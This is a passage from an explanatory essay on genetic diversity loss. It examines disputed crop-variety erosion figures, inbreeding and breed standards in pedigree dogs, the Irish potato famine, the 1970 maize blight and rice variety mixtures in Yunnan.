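As people repeated the claim, they turned a prediction about varieties in Europe into a finding about genetic diversity worldwide. Fowler later worked at FAO and told the Director-General's office that this use was inaccurate, but the organisation kept using the number. An EU strategy document even dated the loss to the years since 1990, as the same blog pointed out in *Genetic erosion gets worse* (2011).

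Another post there, *100% sure that 75% is incorrect*, explains that a real estimate would require counting the varieties lost for every crop and country, such as tomato varieties in Italy and bean landraces in Mexico. Somebody would then have to allow for varieties with several names and divide by the number that once existed. Nobody has done this. The true figure could be 75%, according to the post, but there is no evidence for it.

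A similar claim, that 93% of American crop varieties have gone extinct, comes from comparing a 1903 list of varieties with the US Department of Agriculture's collection in 1983. A variety missing from that collection could still have been growing in a garden. Fowler replies that few such varieties have reappeared, so most are probably gone for practical purposes, and adds that losing varieties is not the same as losing genetic diversity. For example, a reader commenting on the 2017 post quotes the geneticist Steve Tanksley, who thinks that probably no more than ten mutant genes produce all the shapes and colours of traditional tomatoes. If so, a gardener could lose dozens of named varieties and still have all of those alleles.

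### What the studies found

Scholars have also disagreed about whether landraces are disappearing from farms. In *Reply to Brush et al.*, Dyer, López-Feldman and colleagues (2014) quote the view that, after thirty years of research, genetic erosion was still more a presumption than a demonstrated fact. They had tested this view, and in the reply they defend their findings against critics who called them unsupported.

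The evidence for loss is now much broader. Khoury and 14 colleagues reviewed 232 primary articles from 1939 to 2021. According to New Phytologist, which published the review, 95% of the studies found a change in diversity and almost 80% found some loss. The table gives the results by setting. The percentages add up to more than 100 because an article can report loss in one respect and an increase in another.

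| Setting | Articles | Loss | No loss in some respect | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landraces on farms | 139 | 86% | 34% | 24% |
| Modern varieties | 105 | 68% | 44% | 48% |
| Wild relatives of crops | 33 | 91% | 18% | 15% |
| Gene banks | 28 | 86% | 43% | 29% |
| All primary articles | 232 | 79% | 37% | 30% |

"Almost 80%" is the share of studies that found a loss of diversity, not the share of diversity lost. Suppose ten studies each cover one district, and each district has lost one of its fifty bean varieties. All ten studies find loss, yet each district still has 98% of its varieties. If every lost variety still grows in another district, the region as a whole has lost none. Researchers may also be more likely to study places where they suspect a decline, which would raise that share. The blog's post on the review, *“Almost 80%” is the new 75%*, jokes about the likely confusion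 and stresses that the size of the loss varied hugely with species, region, scale and method.

The review is good evidence that loss is widespread, particularly among landraces and wild relatives. The evidence is much more evenly balanced for modern varieties, where a different kind of study can better measure how much diversity has been lost.

In 2010 van de Wouw and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 44 papers on crop varieties released in the twentieth century. The papers covered eight crops, and 26 were on wheat. *Breeding Has Increased the Diversity of Cultivated Tomato in The Netherlands* summarises the results. Wheat diversity was lowest from the 1960s to the 1980s, at 6% below its level in the first half of the century, and recovered in the 1990s. Diversity in the other seven crops dipped in the 1960s and recovered sooner. *Estimation of loss of genetic diversity in modern Japanese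 cultivars* says breeders probably reversed the trend by crossing in new material. It also found a decline in the diversity of Japanese pears, which may only be starting to reverse.

Other studies differ more on the size of the change than on its direction. The Dutch tomato study found that diversity among greenhouse varieties had risen about nine-fold since the 1960s. *Genetic Diversity Revealed by Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Markers* reports that durum wheat followed the pattern of the meta-analysis, with a narrower genetic base in the 1960s and 1970s and a wider one afterwards. By contrast, *How Important Are Genetic Diversity and Cultivar Uniformity in Wheat?* (Metakovsky, Melnik and colleagues, 2024) describes the diversity of one group of wheat storage proteins as high and stable throughout the century.

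The 6% dip is smaller than the losses in older warnings, but it mainly compares modern varieties with earlier products of breeding. It leaves out most of the diversity that disappeared when farmers first gave up landraces. It also describes the varieties that breeders released, and farmers may plant most of their land with only two or three of them. A recovery doesn't mean that the same alleles came back, since new material from a wild relative can raise average diversity while an old landrace's alleles stay lost.

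### Scale and speed

FAO's *The Third Report on the State of the World's Plant Genetic Resources* (2025) is the widest survey of the present state of landraces, drawing on information from 128 countries. The surveys it collected found that, on average, 6% of the diversity of farmers' varieties and landraces was under threat. The figure was at least 18% in nine of 18 subregions. A simple average over the subregions would therefore be at least 9%, so the global figure must be weighted towards places with many surveyed varieties and few threatened ones.

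The report also gives a much higher number, 42%, for the share of all surveyed plant groups that had disappeared from at least one area where they used to grow. The surveyed groups include wild food plants and wild relatives of crops. The 42% measures local loss, so a plant that has vanished from one valley counts even if it thrives in the next. FAO says countries still need to develop a globally accepted method for assessing genetic erosion on farms.

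The rate of loss has varied as much as the amount. If maize lost 30% of its nucleotide diversity over 9,000 years, it lost an average of about 0.003 percentage points a year. Wheat varieties lost 6% in roughly half a century, or about 0.1 points a year, which is dozens of times as fast. The two measures are not strictly comparable, though, and wheat recovered. Landraces can disappear even faster. The studies of them in Khoury's review covered a median of 28 years, and some recorded the complete disappearance of particular landraces in that time. Whether their alleles were also lost depends on what neighbouring farmers still grow and what gene banks had collected.

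## What did breed standards do to dogs?

Dog breeders in the nineteenth century began to select mainly for looks, whereas farmers mostly gave up their landraces because new varieties yielded more. This makes modern dogs the clearest historical case of selection by taste.

People kept distinct types of dog for thousands of years, usually for work such as hunting, herding or guarding. *A new future for dog breeding* (Proschowsky, Arendt and colleagues, 2025) traces the modern breed to Victorian Britain. The first documented dog show took place in Newcastle in 1859. Some exhibitors cheated, for example by dyeing their dogs' coats. In 1873 a group of sportsmen founded the Kennel Club to fight fraud by recording each dog's identity and parents. The club's first studbook listed 40 breeds, and by 2023 the club recognised more than 200.

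Many breeds began as crosses. Breeders made the golden retriever by crossing a yellow retriever with a spaniel, a setter, a Labrador and a bloodhound over several generations. Much of the loss of genetic variety came later, once breeders mated dogs only within their own breed.

### Standards, studbooks and popular sires

A breed standard is a kennel club's written description of how dogs of a breed should look and behave. Show judges give prizes to the dogs that fit the standard best, and other breeders then want puppies from the winners. Under the American Kennel Club's standard, a bulldog's face should be "extremely short", and the distance from the eyes to the tip of the nose should be "as short as possible", which gives breeders no point at which to stop. The British standard has "relatively short" instead.

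Breeds can also become more extreme while the wording of their standards stays the same. The German shepherd standard describes a back that slopes "slightly downwards", but in many dogs the slope has become steeper. Proschowsky and colleagues suggest that in a row of very similar dogs, the one with the most exaggerated features stands out to the judge and wins. Other breeders then aim for the same look, and the next winner has to be more extreme still. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but old and new pictures of the same breeds show the trend.

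A studbook is a register of a breed's founders and their descendants. At first, breeders could often add an unrelated dog if it looked right. They gradually lost this option, and the Kennel Club officially closed its registry on 1 January 1971. A puppy can join a closed register only if both its parents belong to the breed, so no new alleles come in from other dogs. Some breeds also went through bottlenecks after their founding. *The challenges of pedigree dog health* (Farrell, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2015) reports that several British breeds shrank to 20 dogs or fewer during the world wars.

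Popular sires are males that father a large share of a breed's puppies, often because they have won at shows. A healthy champion can carry a harmful recessive allele and pass it to about half of his puppies. The disease appears only when his descendants mate with each other, and by then the allele may be common in the breed. Some breeders replace an overused champion with his brother, but Lewis and colleagues point out that this has limited effect because close relatives share many genes.

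Breeds lose more to standards than the alleles for other coats, sizes and shapes. Standards also reduce the effective number of parents, because sires often become popular by winning at shows. In *Population Structure Analysis of the Border Collie Dog Breed in Hungary*, Ács, Bokor and Nagy (2019) attribute falling genetic variability partly to breeders who repeatedly choose dogs with similar show traits.

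### The Kennel Club's pedigree records

Lewis and colleagues analysed pedigrees from 1980 to 2014 for all 215 breeds that the Kennel Club then recognised. Two of the three authors worked for the club, but their results for the early years reflect poorly on breeders. Inbreeding rose fastest in the 1980s and 1990s. Throughout those two decades, the average inbreeding coefficient (F) rose by far more than 0.01 per generation, the rate that corresponds to an effective population size (N_e) of 50.

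The losses slowed after 2000, when Britain relaxed its quarantine rules and made it easier to breed from foreign dogs. By the end of the period, average inbreeding was falling. Part of this apparent recovery may be due to incomplete records, because imported dogs often have gaps in their pedigrees, and two dogs look less related than they are if their shared ancestors are missing.

Of the 121 breeds with more than 50 registrations a year, five became less inbred over the 35-year period. In the other 116, effective population size (N_e) ranged from 24 for the Manchester Terrier to 919 for the Borzoi. It was below 100 in 68 breeds and below 50 in 29 of those. These figures measure only how fast each breed lost variation during that period, so a breed with a high N_e may still have lost much of its variation earlier.

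Popular breeds did no better than rare ones. The English Springer Spaniel had almost 10,900 registrations a year and an N_e of 45, while the Sealyham Terrier had 87 registrations and an N_e of 111. The spaniel may be better off than its N_e suggests, because the breed probably consists of fairly separate working, show and pet lines. Each line loses variation, but different lines lose different alleles, so a breeder can recover lost variation by crossing the lines.

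### Inbreeding in today's breeds

A dog's DNA reflects inbreeding even among ancestors that predate its written pedigree. Bannasch, Famula and colleagues (2021) used commercial DNA test results from 49,378 dogs in *The effect of inbreeding, body size and morphology on health*. They converted the median heterozygosity of each of 227 breeds into an estimate of F, the inbreeding coefficient. The average was 0.249, compared with 0.25 for puppies of full siblings whose own parents were unrelated, and about 0.06 for puppies of first cousins. Only 12 breeds had an F below 0.10.

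A breed can reach an F of 0.25 without breeders routinely mating brothers with sisters. About 38 generations of dogs have lived since the Kennel Club was founded, if we use the average of 3.9 years per generation that Lewis and colleagues found. In that time, random mating alone would bring a closed population with a constant N_e of about 66 to that level.

Owners can easily miss this inbreeding. Dreger, Rimbault and colleagues (2016), in *Whole-genome sequence, SNP chips and pedigree structure*, compared pedigrees with DNA. Five-generation pedigrees gave average inbreeding coefficients (F) of only 0.02 to 0.06 for the 11 breeds they covered, while DNA gave 0.18 to 0.54. A short pedigree treats its earliest dogs as unrelated, although in a closed breed they usually share many ancestors.

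### Inbreeding and visits to the vet

Bannasch and colleagues then compared inbreeding with health records from the pet insurer Agria for 162 of the breeds. Most of the records came from Sweden, where about 40% of dogs are insured. The researchers divided the number of veterinary events, excluding preventive care, by the total time the dogs were insured. A rate of 1,500 events per 10,000 dog-years means that 10,000 dogs insured for one year would have about 1,500 events in total.

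| Dogs | Number of breeds | Events per 10,000 dog-years | Compared with mixed breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed breeds | – | 1,265 | – |
| Breeds with F below 0.125 | 11 | 1,282 | 1% more |
| Breeds with F from 0.125 to 0.25 | 66 | 1,537 | 22% more |
| Breeds with F above 0.25 | 85 | 1,626 | 29% more |

The pattern is clear, but the figures are breed averages. The dogs in the DNA sample were generally not the ones in the insurance records, so the study cannot show whether the more inbred dogs within a breed get ill more often. The average age of insured dogs also differs between breeds, and insurers end cover earlier for some breeds than for others. Owners of some breeds may go to the vet sooner.

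Research on individual dogs avoids some of these problems. Bannasch and colleagues cite a study of golden retrievers in which the more inbred dogs had smaller litters. But nearly all dogs in a typical breed are quite inbred, so such studies have few outbred dogs for comparison.

Several breeds don't fit the pattern. Border Terriers, Basenjis, Collies and English Setters are highly inbred but have few veterinary events, while Malinois and Pomeranians are less inbred and have many. Across all the breeds, the rank correlation between inbreeding and events was only 0.29, where 1 would mean the two rankings agreed perfectly. The healthy inbred breeds may have lost some harmful alleles through purging, in which animals with two copies of a recessive allele fail to breed and the allele becomes rarer. Purging works best on alleles that do serious damage early in life.

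### Harms from the chosen traits and harms from inbreeding

Some dogs are ill because of the traits people chose. Flat-faced dogs are the best-documented example. Their skulls are short, but the soft tissue inside has not shrunk to match, so many have trouble breathing and keeping cool. Their shallow eye sockets expose their eyes to injury. Bulldog puppies have such large heads that, in some studies, vets delivered up to 94% of litters by Caesarean section.

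In the insurance records, the 14 flat-faced breeds had a median of 1,829 events per 10,000 dog-years, compared with 1,508 for the other 148 breeds. Flat-faced breeds also had a higher median inbreeding coefficient (0.319 compared with 0.245), so face shape might not account for the whole difference.

To separate the effect of inbreeding from that of size, Bannasch and colleagues built a statistical model of the 148 breeds without flat faces that predicts a breed's events from its average weight and inbreeding (F). For a 30 kg dog, the predicted number of events rises 10%, from about 1,535 at an F of 0 to 1,688 at an F of 0.40. The lower figure is partly an extrapolation because few breeds have an F near 0.

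By the same estimate, the extra inbreeding of flat-faced breeds would add only about 29 events, less than a tenth of the 321-event gap. Flat-faced breeds are also lighter than the others, and the model predicts fewer events for lighter dogs. Head shape, or something else these breeds share, must therefore account for most of the difference.

Body size is also a matter of taste in many breeds. In the model, a 60 kg dog has 37% more predicted events than a 5 kg dog at an F of 0.25, and about 16 kg of extra weight adds as many events as raising F from 0 to 0.40. Differences between breeds, such as size and face shape, therefore probably explain much of the 29% excess among the most inbred breeds.

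The latest research supports the finding on flat faces. In *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’*, McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues (2026) review records from British veterinary practices. Vets diagnosed 24% more disorders a year in flat-faced dogs than in crossbreds, after the figures were adjusted for weight, sex, neutering and insurance. The researchers argue strongly for change, but they also report that 20 of the 30 most common disorders were about equally likely in flat-faced dogs and other dogs. Flat-faced dogs were more prone to eight of the others and less prone to two.

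Flat-faced dogs also die younger. McMillan, Bielby and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of companion dog breeds*, studied 584,734 British dogs and found a median lifespan of 11.2 years for flat-faced purebreds, compared with 12.8 for those with medium-length skulls. Estimates for single breeds vary widely. McMillan and colleagues put the median for French Bulldogs at 9.8 years, while McGreevy and colleagues cite 4.5. The lower figure is probably misleading because the breed had recently become very popular. When most dogs of a breed are young, most of those that die are young too, even if the rest live much longer. McMillan and colleagues used a method that also accounts for dogs still alive. Wong, Williamson and Taylor (2025), in *Demography and Causes of Mortality of Pugs Under Primary Veterinary Care*, found that pugs in Australia died at a median age of 10, with obstructed airways among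 the main causes.

Farrell and colleagues count 396 inherited disorders in pedigree dogs. More than 80 are directly or indirectly linked to a breed standard. The rest, over three quarters of the total, have no such link, and many of them spread through small numbers of founders, popular sires and inbreeding. These counts don't measure how much dogs suffer, because a rare eye disease counts as much as the breathing trouble that affects a large share of pugs.

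Inbreeding can also make the harms from chosen traits harder to undo. To produce bulldogs that breathe more easily, breeders need bulldogs with better airways, and a breed that has lost much of its variation has fewer of them. In 2023, Norway's Supreme Court ruled that breeding cavalier King Charles spaniels from the existing gene pool violates the country's animal welfare law. It allowed bulldog breeding to continue, but only under a programme to reduce the breed's diseases.

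Buyers share responsibility with judges and kennel clubs. Proschowsky and colleagues report that the share of newly registered dogs in Denmark with a kennel club pedigree fell from 63.5% in 1994 to 31.8% in 2023, and that the share is especially low in many companion breeds. French Bulldogs made up 7% of British dogs under one year old in 2019, more than any other breed. Many people who want a flat-faced dog buy one without asking whether it meets a written standard, so changing the standards would affect only some puppies.

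### Healthy pedigree dogs

Mixed-breed dogs are not always healthier than purebreds, although many people believe they are. Oberbauer, Belanger and colleagues compared 24 inherited disorders in the two groups and found no detectable difference for 13, a higher risk in mixed breeds for one and a higher risk in purebreds for ten. Their later paper, *Ten inherited disorders in purebred dogs by functional breed groupings* (2015), used the records of a Californian veterinary hospital to examine those ten disorders by breed group. For seven of them, the extra risk was limited to certain groups of breeds, and most groups were no worse off than mixed breeds.

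One reason may be that some disease alleles are older than the breeds and exist throughout the dog population. Many mixed-breed dogs also have purebred ancestors. The hospital treated many referred cases, so its patients may not represent dogs in general.

A standard can also protect dogs from a disease. Spinal disc disease is most common in breeds with long backs and short legs. Many purebred groups had a higher risk of it, but terriers had it less often than mixed-breed dogs of similar weight, probably because their standards generally favour a short back.

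McMillan and colleagues found that purebred dogs lived slightly longer than crossbreds, with median lifespans of 12.7 and 12.0 years. Of the 155 breeds, 47% had longer medians than the crossbreds, 26% had shorter ones and the rest did not clearly differ. Most earlier studies had found that crossbreds live longer, and differences in how owners care for the two groups could affect either result. At the least, the new figures show that pedigree dogs do not die young as a rule. Yorkshire Terriers had a low N_e in the Kennel Club's records, yet they typically live to about 13.6 years, according to *Yorkshire Terriers under primary veterinary care in the UK*.

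The Danish-Swedish Farmdog shows that a breed can have a consistent look with little inbreeding. Breeders re-established this small dog in the 1980s, and the Scandinavian kennel clubs have kept its register open. An authorised judge may admit a dog that resembles the breed even if nothing is known of its parents. Bannasch and colleagues list the Farmdog and the Mudi, a Hungarian herding dog, among the breeds with low inbreeding.

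The Farmdog's short history as a registered breed may also have helped keep inbreeding low. It has had only about ten generations since the 1980s, and even a closed population with an N_e of 50 would have seen F rise by only about 0.10 over that time. Still, the example is good evidence that breeders can select for a standard without closing the studbook, though only while suitable dogs exist outside the register.

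### Less variety within breeds, more between them

A Great Dane and a Chihuahua differ more in size and shape than any two wolves. Breeding dogs to suit human taste greatly increased the species' visible variety but narrowed each breed's gene pool.

Suppose people made a hundred dog breeds from a population that had two alleles of a gene, A and B, in equal numbers. If each breed later lost one allele by chance, no breed would have any variation left at this gene. But about half the breeds would have A and the rest B, so dogs as a whole would have lost almost no variation. The variation once found within one population would now be between breeds.

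*Genetic structure of the purebred domestic dog* (2004) reports that differences between breeds account for about 30% of the genetic variation in a sample of 85 breeds. Differences between human populations typically account for 5 to 10% of human genetic variation. The researchers could assign 99% of the dogs to the right breed from DNA alone.

VonHoldt, Pollinger and colleagues reached a similar result in *Genome-wide SNP and haplotype analyses reveal a rich history underlying dog domestication* (2010), using far more genetic markers. They found that 65% of the variation was within breeds, 31% was between breeds of the same broad group, such as spaniels or retrievers, and only about 4% was between the groups. Two retriever breeds can therefore look alike and still have quite different gene pools.

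The loss of genetic diversity within breeds is mostly recent. *Canine Morphology* cites a model in which dogs lost about 5% of their nucleotide diversity during domestication, while a typical breed lost 35% when it was formed. Across all breeds, dogs still have about as much nucleotide diversity as humans.

Dogs' varied shapes make them seem more genetically varied than they are. vonHoldt and colleagues conclude that breeders produced this variety of shapes from a "limited genetic toolkit", partly by crossing dogs with striking new features into other lines. A few genes can produce many different forms, as with the shapes and colours of traditional tomatoes. The number of dog breeds is therefore a poor measure of dogs' genetic variety.

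Dogs kept so much variety as a species because breeders wanted different things and maintained separate populations. If every kennel club had adopted the same standard and a single closed studbook, the alleles that one breed lost would not have survived in another. Some breeds are still dividing. Ács and colleagues found a detectable genetic difference between Hungarian Border Collies bred for shows and those bred for work, and the show dogs can lose an allele that the working dogs still carry.

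## What did genetic uniformity contribute to the crop failures of 1845 and 1970?

Inbreeding harms dogs gradually, through illness in individual animals, but a shared weakness can do sudden harm when a new disease arrives. The standard examples are the Irish potato famine, which began in 1845, and the blight that struck maize in the United States in 1970. Farmers and seed companies adopted the affected plants for practical reasons, with little regard to taste or looks. The two cases can therefore help show whether uniformity makes a population fragile, but not whether following taste makes it uniform.

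### The Lumper

Farmers rarely grow potatoes from seed, and instead plant tubers saved from the harvest. Each tuber grows into a clone of its parent, so the plants of a potato variety are genetically identical apart from rare mutations. In a field of landrace maize, a few plants may happen to resist a new disease, and their seeds make the next crop slightly more resistant. If a field is planted with a single potato clone that is susceptible to the disease, almost any plant in it will be susceptible too.

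The Lumper, the potato most closely associated with the famine, reached Ireland from Scotland early in the nineteenth century. Ó Gráda writes in *The Lumper Potato and the Famine* that Irish farmers had grown dozens of varieties before then. The Lumper spread quickly because it yielded more, tolerated poor soil and produced reliable harvests.

Few people liked the Lumper. The poor preferred the Apple, a premium variety, and even the coarser Cup. Tests from the 1830s imply that the Apple was about 28% dry matter, the Cup 24% and the Lumper only 21%. Labourers ate 10 to 14 pounds of potatoes a day, and they would have needed a third more Lumpers than Apples for the same dry matter. When the English radical William Cobbett visited Waterford in 1834, he heard that employers did not let labourers taste the Apple potatoes they dug, and sent them to another field to dig Lumpers for their meals.

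The evidence suggests that Ireland grew more varieties of potato before the famine than the popular account allows. In that account, the country grew a single kind, which happened to have no resistance to blight. Ó Gráda agrees that the Lumper was dominant by the 1840s but thinks historians have exaggerated how completely people relied on it. In an official inquiry of 1835–36, complaints about bad potatoes came disproportionately from the west, with nine of the 21 from Galway and Mayo. A century later, people interviewed about the famine still remembered names such as White Rocks, Thistlewhippers and Millers' Thumbs, though some of those potatoes may date from after the famine, and one variety may have had several names.

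All the other varieties that Irish farmers commonly grew also succumbed to the blight, not just the Lumper. If farmers had planted equal areas of Lumpers, Apples and Cups, they would probably still have lost most of their potatoes, because the varieties differed in taste, yield and starch but none had effective resistance.

### The blight and the famine

*Phytophthora infestans*, the fungus-like organism that causes potato blight, rots both leaves and tubers. Saville and Ristaino (2021), in *Global historic pandemics caused by the FAM-1 genotype of Phytophthora infestans*, write that it appeared near the ports of New York and Philadelphia in 1843. Growing potatoes from tubers keeps a variety uniform but also helps to spread the disease, which travels long distances mainly in infected tubers that farmers buy for planting. Observers in Belgium noticed the blight at the end of June 1845, and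 it soon reached Ireland.

About a million people died in the Irish famine, and at least another million emigrated. In *The rise and fall of the Phytophthora infestans lineage*, Yoshida, Schuenemann and colleagues (2013) compared DNA from 11 dried plant samples from the nineteenth century with 15 modern strains. They found that a single strain caused the epidemic in Ireland, Britain, continental Europe and North America. The strain alone therefore cannot explain why Ireland suffered most. Yoshida and colleagues point to the Irish population's greater dependence on potatoes.

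Poverty made this dependence dangerous, because a family that lived on the potatoes from its own plot had little money to buy grain when the crop rotted. The potatoes' genetic weakness explains why they rotted, but it does not by itself explain a million deaths. Yoshida, Burbano and colleagues (2014), in *Mining Herbaria for Plant Pathogen Genomes*, say that political, social and economic circumstances made the disease so deadly. In 1847, for example, the British government closed soup kitchens that had been feeding around three million people a day and left most of the cost of further relief to local taxpayers in Ireland.

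Yoshida, Burbano and colleagues conclude that the epidemic was so severe because the potatoes of the time were extremely susceptible. The famine strain itself does not seem to have been unusually aggressive.

### Few haplotypes, large differences

A potato plant has four copies of each chromosome. In *The phased pan-genome of tetraploid European potato*, Sun, Tusso and colleagues (2025) reconstructed all four for ten historical varieties, including the Lumper, which gave them 40 copies of the genome to compare. Stretches of 10,000 DNA letters had an average of nine distinct versions, or haplotypes, out of a possible 40.

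Some haplotypes were also much more common than others. When the researchers compared the copies in pairs, about a fifth of the pairs were almost identical, which is what we would expect if each stretch had only four or five equally common haplotypes.

Yet the potatoes had very high nucleotide diversity, the measure that geneticists used to compare maize with teosinte. On average, two copies differed at one DNA letter in 56, about 20 times the diversity found in humans. Diversity can be high even when there are few versions, if those versions differ greatly from each other, just as a shelf of 40 books can contain only nine titles, each in a different language.

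The potato's history explains why European potatoes have few haplotypes and why those haplotypes differ so much. While people in South America were domesticating the potato, it crossed with wild species from further south, which made its haplotypes very different from one another. DNA from those species now makes up about 40% of a typical European potato's genome. Later, only a few plants crossed the Atlantic, and the Max Planck Institute for Plant Breeding Research's *European potato genome decoded* (2025) notes that most of them could not cope with European conditions. A bottleneck like this removes haplotypes but does not make the remaining ones more alike.

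The study cannot show exactly what was growing in Ireland in 1845. The ten varieties date from about 1810 to 1932, and the researchers could choose only from varieties that survived in a gene bank. The blight eliminated many susceptible potatoes, some of which may have had haplotypes that no longer exist.

Still, the results show why average diversity is a poor guide to a crop's safety from disease. A Lumper plant could have up to four very different versions of a gene, but its neighbour had the same four. In a diverse field of barley, most of the variation is between plants. A disease that kills some plants will spare others only if the plants differ in ways that affect resistance.

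Breeders found effective blight resistance outside the European potato, in *Solanum demissum*, a wild Mexican species that they began crossing with potatoes early in the twentieth century. The crosses brought in several resistance genes, which produce receptors that detect particular proteins from the blight organism and set off the plant's defences. The famine strain had forms of these proteins that the receptors can detect, so Yoshida, Burbano and colleagues think it probably could not infect most modern varieties. A few genes could therefore have protected the crop, although millions of other DNA differences did not.

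The blight organism's own history was similar. The famine strain was a clonal lineage with little variation, yet it spread to six continents, and Saville and Ristaino identified it in about 73% of the historic samples they tested. Its low diversity did it little apparent harm while potatoes everywhere lacked resistance. By the end of the 1950s, another lineage had almost completely replaced it. Resistance breeding is a plausible reason, though researchers have few samples from the decades when this happened. Other strains could still infect the new resistant potatoes, and blight remains the most destructive potato disease.

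### One cytoplasm in most of America's maize

American farmers in 1970 planted many different maize hybrids rather than a single clone. Seed companies produce a hybrid by growing two inbred lines side by side and letting one pollinate the other. They have to stop the mother plants from pollinating themselves, which originally meant removing the tassels, the male flowers at the top of each plant.

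Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, or cms-T, meant that seed companies no longer had to remove the tassels from the plants they used as mothers. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. It contains mitochondria, which supply the cell with energy and have a little DNA of their own. Plants with cms-T produce no working pollen unless they also have certain genes in the nucleus. Seed companies could supply those genes through the father so that the farmer's crop would still produce pollen.

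Maize inherits its cytoplasm only from the mother. Two hybrids could therefore differ in thousands of nuclear genes and still have the same cytoplasm, much as different AI products can run on the same model. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) reports that more than 85% of the hybrids farmers grew had cms-T cytoplasm.

Southern corn leaf blight is a fungal disease that had seldom caused serious losses. A new form of the fungus, race T, makes a toxin that harms maize with cms-T. According to the PlantwisePlus Knowledge Bank's *Cochliobolus heterostrophus (southern leaf spot)*, race T attacks no other maize. Researchers found race T in the Philippines in 1961, and it appeared in the main American maize region in 1969. The weather in 1970 suited the fungus, which damaged stalks, ears and kernels as well as leaves.

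Estimates put the national loss at 15% or 16% of the crop, worth about a billion dollars at the time. If maize with cms-T made up 85% of the crop and suffered all the damage, it lost a little under a fifth of its yield on average. Some fields did far worse, but most of the susceptible maize still produced a harvest because the disease did not reach every field early enough, or in the right weather, to destroy the crop.

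*Blight is right*, a post on the agricultural biodiversity blog that examined the 75% figure for crop losses, discusses whether people have exaggerated the importance of the 1970 maize blight. American maize yields were rising steadily, so 1970 is hard to pick out on a graph. With the upward trend removed, the year stands out more, though less than the drought of 1988 or the floods of 1993. But the weather in 1970 was good for maize, so the blight probably caused the shortfall. The post adds that all maize diseases together were expected to destroy about 12% of the crop in a normal year, and in 1970 the blight alone exceeded that.

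### Bad luck or a predictable mistake?

The US National Academy of Sciences responded to the 1970 crop failure with the National Research Council's *Genetic Vulnerability of Major Crops* (1972). According to *Genetic Diversity in Major Farm Crops on the Farm and in Reserve*, the report's committee concluded that American crop production was genetically vulnerable. The committee recommended that farmers grow more varieties of each crop on a large scale and that breeders make new varieties more diverse.

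Balint-Kurti and Pataky (2024), in *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic*, object to how textbooks have since told the story. They agree that widespread cms-T and a new fungal race together caused the epidemic. But they describe it as an unusual and unlucky result of a technology meant to make seed production more efficient, and reject the claim that breeders made a grievous error. They also stress how quickly publicly funded researchers solved the problem.

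There had been a warning before 1970. In *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025), from University of Wisconsin–Madison Plant Pathology, the plant pathologist Gayle Worf recalls that a seed producer noticed unusual symptoms in the autumn of 1967. The cause was another fungal disease, yellow leaf blight. After a cool, wet spring in 1968, Worf saw that the cms-T mother plants in seed fields were badly diseased, while the father plants beside them were hardly affected.

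Worf and his colleague Deane Arny tested this by planting inbred lines that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm. The lines with cms-T were susceptible and the others were resistant. In the autumn of 1968, Worf told seed producers that they should return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. The chief distributor of inbred seed stood up and asked, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?"

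Worf wrote this down more than fifty years later. His warning was about a different fungus, which was mainly a problem in certain fields, and it did not predict a national epidemic. But it showed, two years in advance, that the cytoplasm in most American maize could make plants susceptible to a disease.

The second fungus also makes the bad luck look less improbable. *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery* (Condon, Elliott and colleagues, 2018) reports that both fungi make toxins that harm the same maize, and that they appeared at about the same time. The genes for race T's toxin are also present in ancestral species, which suggests that they are very old. The toxin gives a fungus little advantage when few plants are sensitive to it, but a great one when 85% of the maize is. Planting cms-T almost everywhere probably did not create the toxin, but it made a fungus that had it far more likely to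 spread. The breeders could have foreseen their general exposure to such a disease, though they were unlucky in the timing and speed of the epidemic.

The industry recovered quickly because it still had corn with normal cytoplasm. A cms-T line makes no pollen, so to maintain one, seed companies had to pollinate it with a fertile line that had the same nuclear genes but normal cytoplasm. In 1971 they abandoned cms-T and went back to removing tassels. By 1972 the disease was no longer a serious problem.

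### Does mixing varieties protect a crop?

The historical record can't show how the same fields would have fared in the same year with more genetic variety. *Genetic diversity and disease control in rice* (Zhu et al., 2000) reports a large trial in Yunnan, China, that directly tested the effect of variety on rice blast, a fungal disease spread by airborne spores. Farmers there grew two main types of rice. Glutinous rice fetched a higher price but was very susceptible to blast, while the more common hybrid rice was mostly resistant.

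In a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management* (Mew, Borromeo and Hardy, 2001), the researchers describe how the trial began. In 1997 they planted different varieties in neighbouring plots of about 0.067 hectares each, but the plots with susceptible varieties still had severe disease. Farmers in another village changed the design, drawing on a practice that some of them had followed since about 1983. They planted one row of glutinous rice after every four rows of hybrid rice, and blast fell sharply.

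In 1998 the researchers and farmers extended this pattern to all the rice fields in five townships (812 hectares), and in 1999 they covered ten townships (3,342 hectares). At 15 sites in 1998 and 30 in 1999, they divided a field into three plots and planted one with the mixture, one with only glutinous rice and one with only hybrid rice. They measured the share of grain-bearing branches that the disease had killed.

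In the mixture, the glutinous rice had 94% less severe blast and yielded 89% more than when it grew alone. The yield figure must already account for how much of each rice the farmers planted, since glutinous rice filled only one row in five. Blast on the hybrid rice was also less severe, by 1–25% in the first year and by an average of 59% in the second. By then the farmers no longer needed to spray the leaves against blast, whereas growers of susceptible rice in the region had sprayed three to eight times a season.

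The mixed fields also produced 826 to 917 kg more rice per hectare than fields with only hybrid rice. Some of this gain came from the extra plants rather than disease control, because the farmers kept the usual number of hybrid plants and added rows of glutinous rice between them.

The trial probably understates how much mixtures protect against blast. The single-variety plots were small and stood among mixed fields, so they would have received fewer spores than in a region without mixtures. Spores from the diseased plots could also drift into the mixed plots beside them.

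Mixtures probably work mainly because they put more distance between susceptible plants. A spore from one susceptible plant often lands on a resistant neighbour and fails to infect it. In simple mixtures, an epidemic's growth rate depends on the logarithm of the share of susceptible plants, so each halving of that share slows the growth by the same amount. In Yunnan, the glutinous plants were also taller than the hybrids, and Berkelaar (2004) notes that this may have given them warmer, drier and brighter conditions that suited the fungus less.

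*Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests a further reason. The two types of rice have different immune systems, so a strain that specialises in one type may do badly on the other.

These effects require varieties that differ in the right way. Berkelaar notes that some of the combinations the researchers tried did not control blast. A farmer who had alternated rows of Lumpers and Apples in 1845 would have gained little, because the blight could infect both. The arrangement also matters, since the same rice varieties protected each other in alternating rows but not in separate plots.

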